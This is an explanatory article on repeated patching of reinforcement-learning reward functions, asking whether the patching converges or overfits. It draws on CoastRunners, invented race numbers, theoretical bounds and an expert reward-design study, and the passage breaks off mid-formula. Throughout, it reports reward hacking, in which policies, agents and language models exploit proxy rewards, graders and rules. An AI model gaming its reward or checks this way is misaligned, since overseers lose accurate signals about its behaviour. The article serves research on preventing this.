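# Does repeated patching of reward functions converge or overfit?

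## What patching a reward means, and how to tell convergence from overfitting

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts in an environment, receives a number for what it did, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that increases the total. The rule that assigns the number is the reward function, and the system's way of choosing actions is its policy. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to train programs that play Go and control robots, and more recently to refine language models that answer questions and write code.

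The true objective is what the designer wants from the system. It seldom works directly as a reward function. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of anecdotes from machine learning researchers, gives two reasons: success may be too rare for the system to learn from, or nobody can state the objective precisely, as with a suitably polite tone of conversation. Designers therefore train on a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that usually correlates with the true objective. An exploit is behaviour that earns a high proxy reward while failing the true objective, and finding one is called reward hacking.

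The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described training a system to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Human players understand that the point is to finish quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and OpenAI used those points as the reward. The system found a lagoon where three targets reappeared soon after each hit, and it steered the boat in circles there. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The learning algorithm worked correctly, and in *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues trace such behaviour to a faulty specification of the task, in which they include the training environment as well as the reward.

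Clark and Amodei suggested alternatives to a hand-written scoring rule for the boat, rather than a better one. One alternative was feedback from people, which has since become the basis of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure. People pick the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training maximises the predicted score, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The learned score is still a proxy. It combines many people's judgements into one number, and an authoritative tone or neat formatting can raise that number without improving the answer.

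*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a list of weighted criteria, with positive weights for things an answer should contain and negative weights for things it should avoid. A language model judges yes or no on each criterion. The reward is the sum of the absolute weights of the good criteria met and the bad ones avoided, divided by the total absolute weight. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 for advising a doctor's visit, 3 for naming side effects and −2 for recommending an unsafe dose. An answer that gives the advice, omits the side effects and avoids the unsafe dose scores (5 + 2) / 10, or 0.7. The designer can see exactly which criteria earn reward, but the policy still learns to pass the rubric as that particular judge applies it.

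### The patching loop

A designer writes a reward function, trains a policy on it and watches what the policy does. If the behaviour looks wrong, the designer works out which part of the reward encourages it, changes that part and trains again. A patch is any change to the reward, its grader or the training environment made after someone has seen an exploit. In a survey of 24 expert practitioners by Booth, Knox and colleagues (*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, 2023), 92% had arrived at their latest reward by trial and error. Language models can now run this loop too. In the systems that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares, a model typically writes candidate rewards as short programs, a computer trains policies on them, and the model revises the most successful candidate.

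Diagnosis is the step in the loop that most easily goes wrong, because bad behaviour can come from poor training as well as from a flawed reward. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) offer a simple test. They alter the observed behaviour just enough to remove the undesirable part, then add up the reward for both versions. If the original earns more, the reward probably encourages the bad behaviour. If it earns less, the problem is more likely in the training, and patching the reward would address the wrong cause.

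Researchers disagree about repeated patching. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, conjecture that it can eventually produce usable rewards, but only slowly and when experts do it. Knox and colleagues object on principle, arguing that the reward defines the problem and a designer should not change the problem to suit one candidate solution. They allow two exceptions. A designer may tune extra rewards that serve only as hints to the learner, provided these stay separate from the true reward, and may revise the reward when watching the system has changed the designer's understanding of the task. Much patching is at least intended to fall under the second exception, as when someone sees a boat on fire in a lagoon and realizes that "score points" was not what they meant.

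### A race with invented numbers

A small version of the boat race, with invented numbers, shows how a patch can work and still fail. An episode lasts 400 steps, and finishing the course takes nearly all of them. Finishing scores 100 points and takes the boat past 15 targets worth 10 points each, for a total of 250. In a lagoon, three targets reappear after every hit, and circling through them once takes 20 steps and scores 30 points. The boat doesn't have time to both race and circle, and if it circles for the whole episode, it scores 600.

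The designer notices that the circling boat hits something on every lap and adds a penalty of 20 per collision. Each tight circle now nets 10, and a full episode of them earns 200, which is less than the boat would earn by finishing. But a wider circle avoids the collisions. It takes 25 steps, so the boat can complete 16 in an episode and earn 480.

| Behaviour over 400 steps | Original reward | With collision penalty | Each target pays once, no penalty |
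|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the course | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Tight circle, with collisions | 600 | 200 | 30 |
| Wide circle, no collisions | 480 | 480 | 30 |

From the start, the wide circle earned more reward than finishing did. The designer never saw it because the tight circle earned even more, and training tends to show only the highest-reward behaviour it has found, so removing the top exploit reveals the next one. A harsher penalty would not have helped either, because a penalty of 2,000 per collision has no effect on a boat that never collides.

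The collision penalty is a symptom patch because it penalises the behaviour the designer happened to observe. Circling earned a high reward because the boat could earn reward from the same target repeatedly. Rewarding each target only once is a cause patch because it removes that feature, and the reward for every circle in the lagoon, whatever its width, drops to 30. The designer could get the same effect without changing the reward by stopping the targets from reappearing. Dharna and colleagues draw this lesson from CoastRunners itself, where a different layout of targets would probably have prevented the endless circling. The distinction between symptom and cause patches also applies to rules written in ordinary language. In the simulated regulations of *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), many patches addressed the visible wording of an exploit, and the mechanism survived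 in more compliant phrasing.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that one family of cause patches leaves the best policy unchanged. These patches give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might rise as the goal gets nearer. They then add a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for each move from s to s′, where γ is the factor by which later rewards are discounted. The reason this is safe is easy to see when γ is 1, because the potential returns to its starting value around any closed loop and the bonuses cancel. A bonus of any other form can make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment.

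Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give the example of a bicycle that loses 1 per move and gains 100 at its goal. With a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal, one move forward and one move back together earn +1, so going back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. Subtracting 3 for each move away brings the total for the two moves back to −2, the same as with no bonus.

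The theorem protects a sound reward from bad hints, but it cannot fix a flawed one. The once-only rule in the race does not meet the theorem's condition, since a boat still gains 10 by leaving its course to pick up a stray target. The rule also doesn't reward speed, so a boat that crosses the finish line on the last step collects the same 250 as a fast one, though the point of a race is to finish quickly. A cause patch blocks one mechanism and leaves the reward's other faults in place.

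### What convergence can mean

Engineers usually say that training has converged when the policy stops changing. By that standard, the boat that circles tightly for 600 points has converged. Convergence in this sense describes the learner, and it is compatible with any amount of reward hacking.

Patching has converged when further training and fresh attacks, meaning new searches for exploits in the patched reward, no longer find any. This is the sense of convergence that matters for whether patching works, and it always depends on the searcher. Krakovna and colleagues note that a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss. A reward that withstood every attack one year can therefore fail the next, even if no one has changed it.

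A designer may instead mean that true performance is close to the best attainable. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues correspondingly call a proxy reward misspecified if the best policy for the proxy does worse on the true objective than the best policy for that objective. Resistance to exploitation does not guarantee good performance. Knox and colleagues discuss the worry that a heavy collision penalty will teach a driving system not to move, and a boat that stays at the start line would likewise fail to win the race without exploiting the reward. Good performance does not show that the reward is sound either, since a weak learner may finish the race only because it never found the lagoon.

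### What a reward can overfit to

In statistics, a model overfits when it does well on the examples used to build it and badly on new ones. Booth and colleagues carry the idea over to rewards. Candidate reward functions take the place of candidate models, and learning contexts take the place of examples, a learning context being an algorithm with its settings and an environment. Write M(r, D) for the average true performance of policies trained on reward r across a set of contexts D. A reward r₁, tuned on a few contexts D₁, is overfit if some other reward r₂ exists such that

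M(r₁, D₁) > M(r₂, D₁), but M(r₁, D) < M(r₂, D)

where D is the wider range of contexts in which people might use the reward. The definition is comparative. A reward that does badly everywhere is merely bad.

This covers overfitting to the learning algorithm, including its settings and how long it trains. According to Knox and colleagues, this commonly happens because designers train briefly during tuning so that they can try many versions, then probably train for much longer once they have settled on a reward. In the invented race, the system might never discover the wide circle in a short run, so the collision penalty would seem to fix the problem completely until the long run began.

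A reward can also overfit to a particular behaviour, the last exploit, as the collision penalty did to the tight circle. The same learner may find the wider circle on its next run, so the fault can appear even if the algorithm stays the same.

A less obvious problem is that the test used to choose between revisions may be too narrow or measure the wrong thing. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) observe in *Inverse Reward Design* that designers make sure a reward works in the scenarios they have thought of, but the system later meets others, such as a new type of terrain. Testing more scenarios would fix that, but it would not help if the test measures the wrong thing. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports such a case from HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated human-shaped robot, where the benchmark's own reward served as the score. Of 67 trained policies,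 9 received more than 75% of that reward on walking and crawling, and the raters judged all 9 unnatural. There were only two raters, both authors of the study, but they also wrote policies by hand that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these scored about as well. Anyone choosing revisions by that score could mistake unnatural movement for an improvement.

### Replaying an old exploit and searching for a new one

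After a patch, the natural check is to rerun the old exploit and see whether it still earns more than the intended behaviour. In the invented race, the patch passes this check, since the tight circle earns 200 and finishing earns 250. It passes because the designer chose the penalty with the tight circle in mind, so the check is a test on the training example. A reward is sound only if no available behaviour that fails the true objective earns more than the best policy that meets it. Rerunning one behaviour picked in advance gives the designer almost no evidence about whether the others satisfy that condition.

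The gap is large in practice. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) patched the automatic tests that score AI agents. The original exploits then succeeded almost nowhere, but a new search showed that only four of the patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) reports the same pattern for rubrics. Right after a rubric's first patch, a new attack found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases.

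Replay is still useful for catching later patches that reopen an old loophole. But showing that a patch generalises requires a search that is free to find other exploits. Training again, the last step of the loop, is such a search, but a weak one if it uses the same algorithm, number of steps and scenarios. A stronger search changes the learner, trains for longer and adds situations that weren't used to choose the patch.

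Some searches for flaws in a reward function need no training. Knox and colleagues took nine published reward functions for self-driving cars, most of them designed by trial and error, and calculated the reward each would give two imagined trips. In one, the car drives well but crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the trip with the crash a higher reward.

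## When repeated correction must end, and when it need not

Suppose a designer lists 1,024 candidate reward functions and the true one is among them. If each correction rules out half of those that remain, ten corrections leave one, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. If the true reward were not on the list, no number of corrections would find it, and the designer might rule out every candidate.

The usual way to make each correction at least halve the list of candidates is the halving algorithm, which Littlestone used in 1988 and which *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Monophonic Halfspaces in Graphs* (2024) describes. Each remaining candidate implies an answer to the case at hand, such as whether a manoeuvre is acceptable, and the system goes with the majority. If a person corrects the system, the majority was wrong, so at least half of the candidates drop out. A designer who instead adopts one candidate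 at a time and replaces it when it fails may eliminate only that candidate with each correction, and could need 1,023 corrections. Ordinary patching is closer to this slower method because training uses a single current reward.

Software researchers use a similar loop to write programs automatically. A computer proposes a program that fits every example so far, and a checker looks for an input on which the program fails and adds it to the examples. According to *Are There Good Mistakes?* (2014), this loop must end with the correct program if the number of candidates is finite, but it may never end if the number is infinite. There are usually infinitely many candidate reward functions, because a weight can take any value in a range, so a guarantee that correcting them will end has to allow small errors.

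### Counting surprises

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) prove a guarantee of this kind in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A system works for one person on a series of tasks, which an adversary may choose. It knows each task's environment and stated goal, such as parallel parking. It doesn't know the person's other concerns, which stay the same across tasks, such as leaving the neighbouring cars room to get out. The system proposes a policy for each task, and the person accepts it if its value, counting both the goal and the concerns, is within ε of the best attainable. Otherwise the person is surprised and shows the system the best behaviour for that task.

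The unknown part of the reward is linear, meaning that it is a weighted sum of d features. The system knows the features but not the weights. Each weight lies between −1 and 1, and the features are scaled so that the totals for any behaviour add up to at most 1 in size. Under these conditions the number of surprises is at most

2d(d + 1) · log(4√d / ε)

where log is the natural logarithm. This is of order d² log(d/ε). In the worst case every algorithm must suffer a number of surprises of order at least d log(1/ε).

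With ten features and a tolerance of 0.01, the upper bound is about 1,570 surprises. Making the tolerance ten times stricter raises it only to about 2,080, but doubling the number of features instead raises it to about 6,290.

The proof is a geometric version of halving. The system keeps a region of weights that could be the true ones, in the shape of an ellipsoid, and acts as if the weights at the centre, c, were correct. Write θ for the true weights, R for the stated goal, x for the feature totals of the system's policy and x* for those of the behaviour the person demonstrates. The person objected, so (θ + R) · (x* − x) > ε. The system chose x as the best option under c, so (c + R) · (x* − x) ≤ 0. Subtracting gives

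(θ − c) · (x* − x) > ε

and the true weights must therefore lie on a known side of a plane through the centre. The system discards the other side and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what is left. This brings back some of the discarded volume, but with ten features the region still shrinks by at least 4.4% per surprise. It cannot shrink forever, because no cut removes weights that are all within ε/2 of the true ones. The bound follows from comparing the starting volume with this minimum.

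To prove the lower bound, Amin and colleagues construct an adversary that tests one weight at a time and chooses the goal so that the system has an even chance of being wrong. Each pass through the d weights causes about d/2 surprises and halves the uncertainty in every weight. The adversary can make about log(1/ε) passes before the remaining errors are too small to count.

The bound limits how many surprises occur, but not when. If the same task keeps coming up, the system can copy the demonstration and cause no surprises, even though its weights are still wrong. An unfamiliar task years later can then cause another, so a long run without exploits is weak evidence that a reward is sound. If the system can choose its own tasks, it can design ones that compare every weight with a threshold at once, and on the order of log(1/ε) demonstrations are enough to identify all the weights. A designer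 who picks test situations for what they would reveal has a similar advantage over one who waits for complaints.

Later work measures the total shortfall instead of counting surprises, in a closely related problem where the person shows the best action every round. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) proves that the expected total never exceeds 2²¹√d, however many rounds there are, and that no method can improve on the √d. The constant is about two million, so the result matters for how the total scales. A finite total still allows infinitely many tiny errors. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (Kitaoka, 2026) rules those out too, but only by assuming that under some set of weights the right choice always beats the alternatives by a fixed margin.

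### Rewards that no policy can exploit

A stricter standard leads to a much more pessimistic result. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ that the two rewards rank in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected totals under each reward. If there is no such pair, the rewards are unhackable. A tie under one reward does not count as a disagreement.

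"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. The owner's true reward ranks them the other way, so the two rewards are a hackable pair. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable as long as the robot cleans each room fully or not at all.

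The second proxy fails once the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot cleans the attic 60% of the time and does nothing else, while another cleans the attic 50% of the time and always cleans the kitchen. The proxy ranks the first robot higher, 0.6 to 0.5, but the second is worth more to the owner, 1.5 to 0.6. When the robot's choices were fixed, it could lower its proxy reward only by giving up a whole rewarded room, and cleaning the one unrewarded room could never outweigh that loss. A robot that acts at random can clean a rewarded room slightly less often in exchange for always cleaning the kitchen.

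The general theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which is roughly a policy together with every policy that small changes to its action probabilities can reach. Two rewards can be unhackable on such a set only if they rank all its policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The set of all stochastic policies contains an open set, and so do the set of near-optimal policies and the set of nearly deterministic policies. Ignoring bad or highly random policies therefore does not avoid the problem.

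The reason is easiest to see for policies that can flip a coin at the start and remember the result. If two rewards are unhackable, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. Consider mixtures that follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst policy otherwise. Under each reward, any other policy has the same value as one of these mixtures. Suppose a policy matches λ = 0.7 under the true reward and λ = 0.3 under the proxy. Switching from it to the mixture with λ = 0.5 would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward, which unhackability rules out. Every policy must therefore match the same λ under both rewards, so the rewards rank all policies the same way. Skalse and colleagues need a different proof for policies that choose afresh at every step, but the conclusion is the same.

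If the system is restricted to a finite set of policies, however, every true reward has a non-constant proxy that ranks the policies differently and still cannot be hacked. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies' visit counts (how often each takes each action in each state) must not all lie on one line. The proof gradually changes the true reward until two policies it ranked differently tie, and stops before any comparison reverses. This guarantees that a safe proxy exists, but the proof constructs it from the true reward, which the designer does not have.

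Taken literally, the theorem means that patching a reward for an ordinary stochastic policy never reaches safety until the reward ranks every policy perfectly. This doesn't contradict the bound on surprises, which ignores losses smaller than ε and covers only the policies the system proposes. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward may undervalue solving climate change, but this hardly matters because the robot won't solve it by accident. A hackable reward also doesn't always lead to hacking. In an earlier study that they cite, training on deliberately imperfect proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings.

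*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a weaker standard, under which hacking occurs only when training on the proxy gives a policy worse than some baseline, such as typical human driving. Repeated correction can meet this standard. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, that their preference-based repair does so once the policy stops changing. But a small error in a reward can still cause a large loss. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which the system must wait a long time after reaching the goal before it can earn more reward. If the proxy mistakenly gives a twentieth of the goal's reward for staying in an intermediate state on the way to the goal, the system earns more on average by staying there forever.

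### Rewards that leave something out

Many flawed rewards omit something the designer values. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about L attributes of the world and a system whose reward includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but limited resources force trade-offs. In the paper's example, a recommendation service has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100.

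An even split gives each attribute 5, for a true value of 20. Suppose the reward counts only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero. The system then raises those two to about 7.1 each and lowers the others to zero. The reward rises from 10 to 14.1 while the true value falls from 20 to 14.1.

The loss can be far worse if an omitted attribute can fall further. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, in that case, optimising any fixed, incomplete reward eventually pushes the true value below any given level. The theorem requires that moving the world far enough in any direction be either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when each attribute has diminishing returns.

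They then let the person replace the reward at regular intervals or switch the system off. This achieves nothing against the worst possible system, which could greatly reduce an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a rewarded one before the person has time to react. The best plan is to switch such a system off at once. Updating the reward works better if the system lowers omitted attributes only where this helps to raise rewarded ones, and changes the world slowly compared with the person's updates. The person can then reward whichever attributes currently add the most value per unit of resource. In the recommendation service, if revenue and engagement are at 7 and diversity and well-being are at 1, the next reward should cover diversity and well-being. Each such update is guaranteed to improve the outcome until the leading attributes add equal value per unit of resource.

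To guarantee the best possible outcome, the system must also leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged, and each new reward must pair the attribute that currently matters most with the one that matters least. In this model, the world converges to its best state without the reward converging. Every reward is incomplete, and the person has to keep replacing it until the world reaches that state. The person must also know at each update how much every attribute matters, including those the current reward omits, and a designer who thinks of collisions only after the boat catches fire doesn't know this.

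### Picking the luckiest revision

Even a designer with the right features has to decide which revision works best, usually by testing. Suppose 100 revisions all produce policies with a true success rate of 50%, and the designer tests each on 50 episodes. The scores will have a standard deviation of about 7 points, and the best of 100 independent scores will typically be about two and a half standard deviations above the average, near 68%. Any one revision has less than a 1% chance of scoring 68% or higher, but there is about a 54% chance that at least one of the 100 will. The designer would then report an improvement of about 18 points that disappears on new episodes. Reducing the expected exaggeration to 3 points would take about 1,750 episodes per revision.

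That calculation assumes someone wrote all 100 revisions in advance. In the patching loop, each revision depends on earlier results, which makes the problem worse. According to *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014), if an analyst fixes m questions in advance, the data needed to answer them all accurately grows only with the logarithm of m. If each question can depend on earlier answers and the analyst relies on plain averages, the data needed can grow in proportion to m. The paper cites Kaggle's data competitions, where entrants repeatedly submit models and see their scores on one test set. Final scores on an unused test set often show that the entrants had overfitted to the first.

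Even a large test set can be overfitted if it is reused. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated random labels and 10,000 random attributes, so no predictor could do better than 50% on new data. They split the data into a training set and a test set of 10,000 examples each. A simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a predictor. Its accuracy on the test set was over 63%. Each chance correlation was tiny, but using the test set to select 500 of them inflated the predictor's accuracy on that set.

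Their remedy, called Thresholdout, puts an algorithm between the analyst and the test set. If a result on the test set is close to the training result, the algorithm returns the training result. If the two differ, it returns the test result with random noise added, which it will do only a limited number of times. The analyst therefore learns little about the test set except when overfitting has occurred. In the same experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false improvement. It protects only against chance, not against a test that measures the wrong thing.

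### What the guarantees take for granted

The bound on surprises holds for a fixed list of features. If the true reward depends on something not on the list, two behaviours can match on every listed feature and so get the same reward under any choice of weights, even though the person strongly prefers one of them. A racing reward based only on progress and targets hit, for example, gives the same score to a careful boat and one that reaches the same totals while ramming its rivals. The designer can add collisions to the list, but the count of surprises then restarts with a higher limit. Going from ten features to eleven, for instance, raises the limit from 1,570 to about 1,900. The process has to end only if the designer eventually stops discovering new features.

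The person must also recognise every error larger than the tolerance. Amin and colleagues argue that a shortfall nobody notices arguably shouldn't count as a mistake. This is reasonable when the objective is the person's own satisfaction, but not when a polished answer hides an error that the reader would have minded. A mistaken correction does more harm than a missed one. In the halving example it can permanently delete the true reward from the list, and *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization* (2026) notes the same danger for methods that cut away regions of possible weights. Some algorithms tolerate mistakes better. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) proves a bound of order n ln T + √(Δ n ln T) for n features and T rounds, where Δ is the total amount by which the person's own choices fell short of the best. If people keep making errors at a steady rate,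 both Δ and the bound keep growing.

Demonstrations have to be informative as well. When the person can show only single runs instead of a complete policy, Amin and colleagues' bound grows to order d²/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. The person must start each run from the exact state where the system went wrong, because a run from the beginning might never reach it.

Finally, each round needs a full search for exploits. The proof by Amin and colleagues assumes that the system finds the best behaviour for its current weights. If training stops early, the system may behave badly even with the true weights, and the resulting correction can rule them out. The loop that writes programs likewise depends on a checker that finds a failing input whenever one exists. Reinforcement learning has no such checker, even for familiar tasks. Skalse and colleagues cite Half-Cheetah, a widely studied simulated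 running task. Better-tuned training produced a way of cartwheeling that beat all previous scores by so much that it broke the simulator.

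## How experts and language models revise rewards by trial and error

Designers who revise rewards in practice have much less to work with than those guarantees assume. They usually have one learning algorithm, a handful of training runs and their own judgement of what they see. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) reports that in the survey by Booth and colleagues, nearly all practitioners used trial and error and 89% called their rewards suboptimal. *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* (Knox) reports that all eight self-driving research teams that described their design process by email had also worked by trial and error.

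Booth and colleagues studied what this kind of tuning does to a reward, using a task small enough for a computer to find the best policy for any reward. They first compared thousands of rewards automatically, then watched 30 experts design their own.

### A gridworld with food and water

The task, Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a small grid with food in one corner, water in another and walls that block some moves. An episode lasts 200 steps, and at each step the agent can move one cell, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. It has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step, and only drinking at the water ends the thirst. The true objective is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry. A good policy drinks, walks to the food, eats until thirst returns and then walks back to the water.

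A reward function here is a list of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, in this order: hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, neither. The list [0, 0, 1, 1] is the true objective. Booth and colleagues let each number take one of nine values from −1 to 1 and discarded lists that plainly favour staying at the water, which left 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, and ranked the reward functions by how often the agents were fed during training. Then they changed one setting of the algorithm and ranked them again.

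If some rewards were simply better than others, the rankings would largely agree. Booth and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of rewards the same way, −1 if they order every pair the opposite way, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.1 means that the rankings agree on 55% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

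They also compared four learning algorithms: Q-learning and three that use neural networks (PPO, A2C and DDQN). Neural networks take longer to train, so this comparison used only 107 rewards, all written by the experts in the later study.

| What changed | Rewards ranked | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
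| Discount factor, 0.8 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO to A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO to Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| PPO to DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| A2C to DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| DDQN to Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
| A2C to Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

How well a reward works with one algorithm or setting therefore barely predicts how well it will work with another. Results for PPO and A2C agree somewhat more than those for the other pairs of algorithms, and the plain objective [0, 0, 1, 1] is the best reward for both. In each of the other five pairs, the best reward differed between the two algorithms.

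Noise can also push a rank correlation towards zero, and averages over ten runs are noisy, so Booth and colleagues reran the most extreme cases many more times. Agents trained on [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] were fed on about 94,000 of 400,000 training steps with a discount factor of 0.8, and on about 12,600 with a discount factor of 0.99. The reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] initially produced 232,055 fed steps with DDQN and 107 with A2C. Over 30 further runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap was still large, though smaller, as one would expect for a pair picked because it was extreme.

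### Thirty experts and an hour each

The 30 participants came from four American research universities. Most were doctoral students, and all had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and could train as many agents as time allowed. The ten whose submissions performed best earned a bonus. Participants spoke aloud as they worked, so the researchers could record the reason for each change.

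The experts tried 4.1 different rewards on average. Almost all of them (97%) added rewards or penalties beyond the true objective, although every available algorithm could learn from the objective alone. Half named a specific error at least once before changing a reward. Others guessed, including one who said, "I'll just assign some arbitrary small value."

Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether that policy was also optimal for the true objective. The test involves no learning algorithm, so any failure comes from the reward itself. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards (83%) passed, but with food and water in opposite corners, only 14 (47%) did. Many of the rewards had overfitted to the easier layouts. The grid has 12 possible layouts, and the software picked one at random for each new agent, so a participant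 who trained four agents saw at most four layouts.

The researchers tested for overfitting to algorithms among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layout. They trained agents on every reward each participant had tried, using standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. They counted a participant's final reward as overfit if, with any of the three algorithms, an earlier reward led to at least 20,000 more fed steps over 5,000 episodes, an average of four per episode. By this measure, 15 of the 22 (68%) had overfitted. Participant 20, for example, tried a reward that gave about 28 fed steps per episode with DDQN, then replaced it with one that gave 0.2.

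The 68% figure is less secure than the results on layouts. The formal definition also requires an overfit reward to beat its rival in the context used for tuning. The researchers did not check this, because they set aside the algorithms and settings the participants had chosen. Some participants may simply have picked a worse reward. Each final reward was also compared with several rivals under three algorithms, which made a gap more likely to appear by chance. The result still shows a practical problem with the loop, because participants typically kept editing after they had written a reward that captured the task, and the procedure included no signal to stop.

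### Why grading states one by one fails

Participant 25 chose a reward by grading the four states. Being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and got 1, and being both was worst and got −1. The participant judged being only hungry (0.3) better than being only thirsty (−0.35), which is defensible because a thirsty agent cannot eat. The resulting reward was [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0].

The grades look reasonable one at a time, but training maximises their sum, which depends on how long the agent spends in each state. Suppose the food and water are nine steps apart, the greatest distance on the 4 × 4 grid. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking is hungry but not thirsty, so it earns 0.3 per step. An agent that does the task properly and reaches the food without becoming thirsty earns the following on a round trip:

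| Stage | Steps | Reward per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food (hungry only) | 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Eat (neither) | 9 on average | 1 | 9 |
| Eat once more as thirst strikes (thirsty only) | 1 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Walk back (hungry and thirsty) | 9 | −1 | −9 |
| Drink (hungry only) | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Whole trip | 29 | | 2.65 |

Spending the same 29 steps at the water earns 8.7. If the agent can become thirsty even while drinking, the average reward there falls to 0.17 per step, but 29 steps still earn 4.9. The trip in the table is also a lucky one, because the agent has only a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of walking nine steps without becoming thirsty. Booth and colleagues found that the best policy for this reward is to stay at the water and drink indefinitely. An agent that follows this policy never eats, so it scores zero on the true objective.

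A list of rewards can work even when it doesn't match how good each state is. Booth and colleagues cite an earlier search by Singh, Lewis and Barto, which found [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5] to be the best reward for a version of the task without a time limit. With those numbers, the round trip earns 4.95 and staying at the water for 29 steps loses 0.29. Yet a fed agent gets 1.0 for being thirsty and only 0.5 for not being thirsty, the reverse of how anyone would rank those two states.

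Most participants (83%) graded states in this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up. Participant 23 said that a positive reward for being only hungry was "not the way to go", but still submitted a reward that gave 0.5 for it. The same mistake can make a driving reward favour crashing over staying parked. In Knox's example, a car earns 1 for each of four steps of progress and loses 1 for crashing, for a total of +3, while a parked car gets 0. Knox also asks whether the word "reward" misleads designers, since it suggests a judgement of a single moment.

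The mistake affects patching because a patch aimed at a symptom often assigns a score to one state that looks bad. Whether the patch works depends on how often the agent enters that state under every policy it might adopt, including policies the designer has not seen.

Booth and colleagues studied only one task, and they acknowledge that results on other tasks could differ. Their experiments concern overfitting to algorithms, settings and layouts. Nobody in the study found an exploit, patched it and then searched for another, so the results cannot show whether a long series of patches would eventually produce a sound reward.

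### Treating the written reward as evidence

One response to these failures is inverse reward design, in which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, gathered in the environments where the designer tested it. Their example is a robot whose designer wants it to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer never thinks of lava, and the test environments contain none. A robot that follows the written reward literally may drive through any lava it meets.

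The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environments they test. Formally, the probability that a designer with true reward w* writes the reward w̃ is proportional to

exp(β × V)

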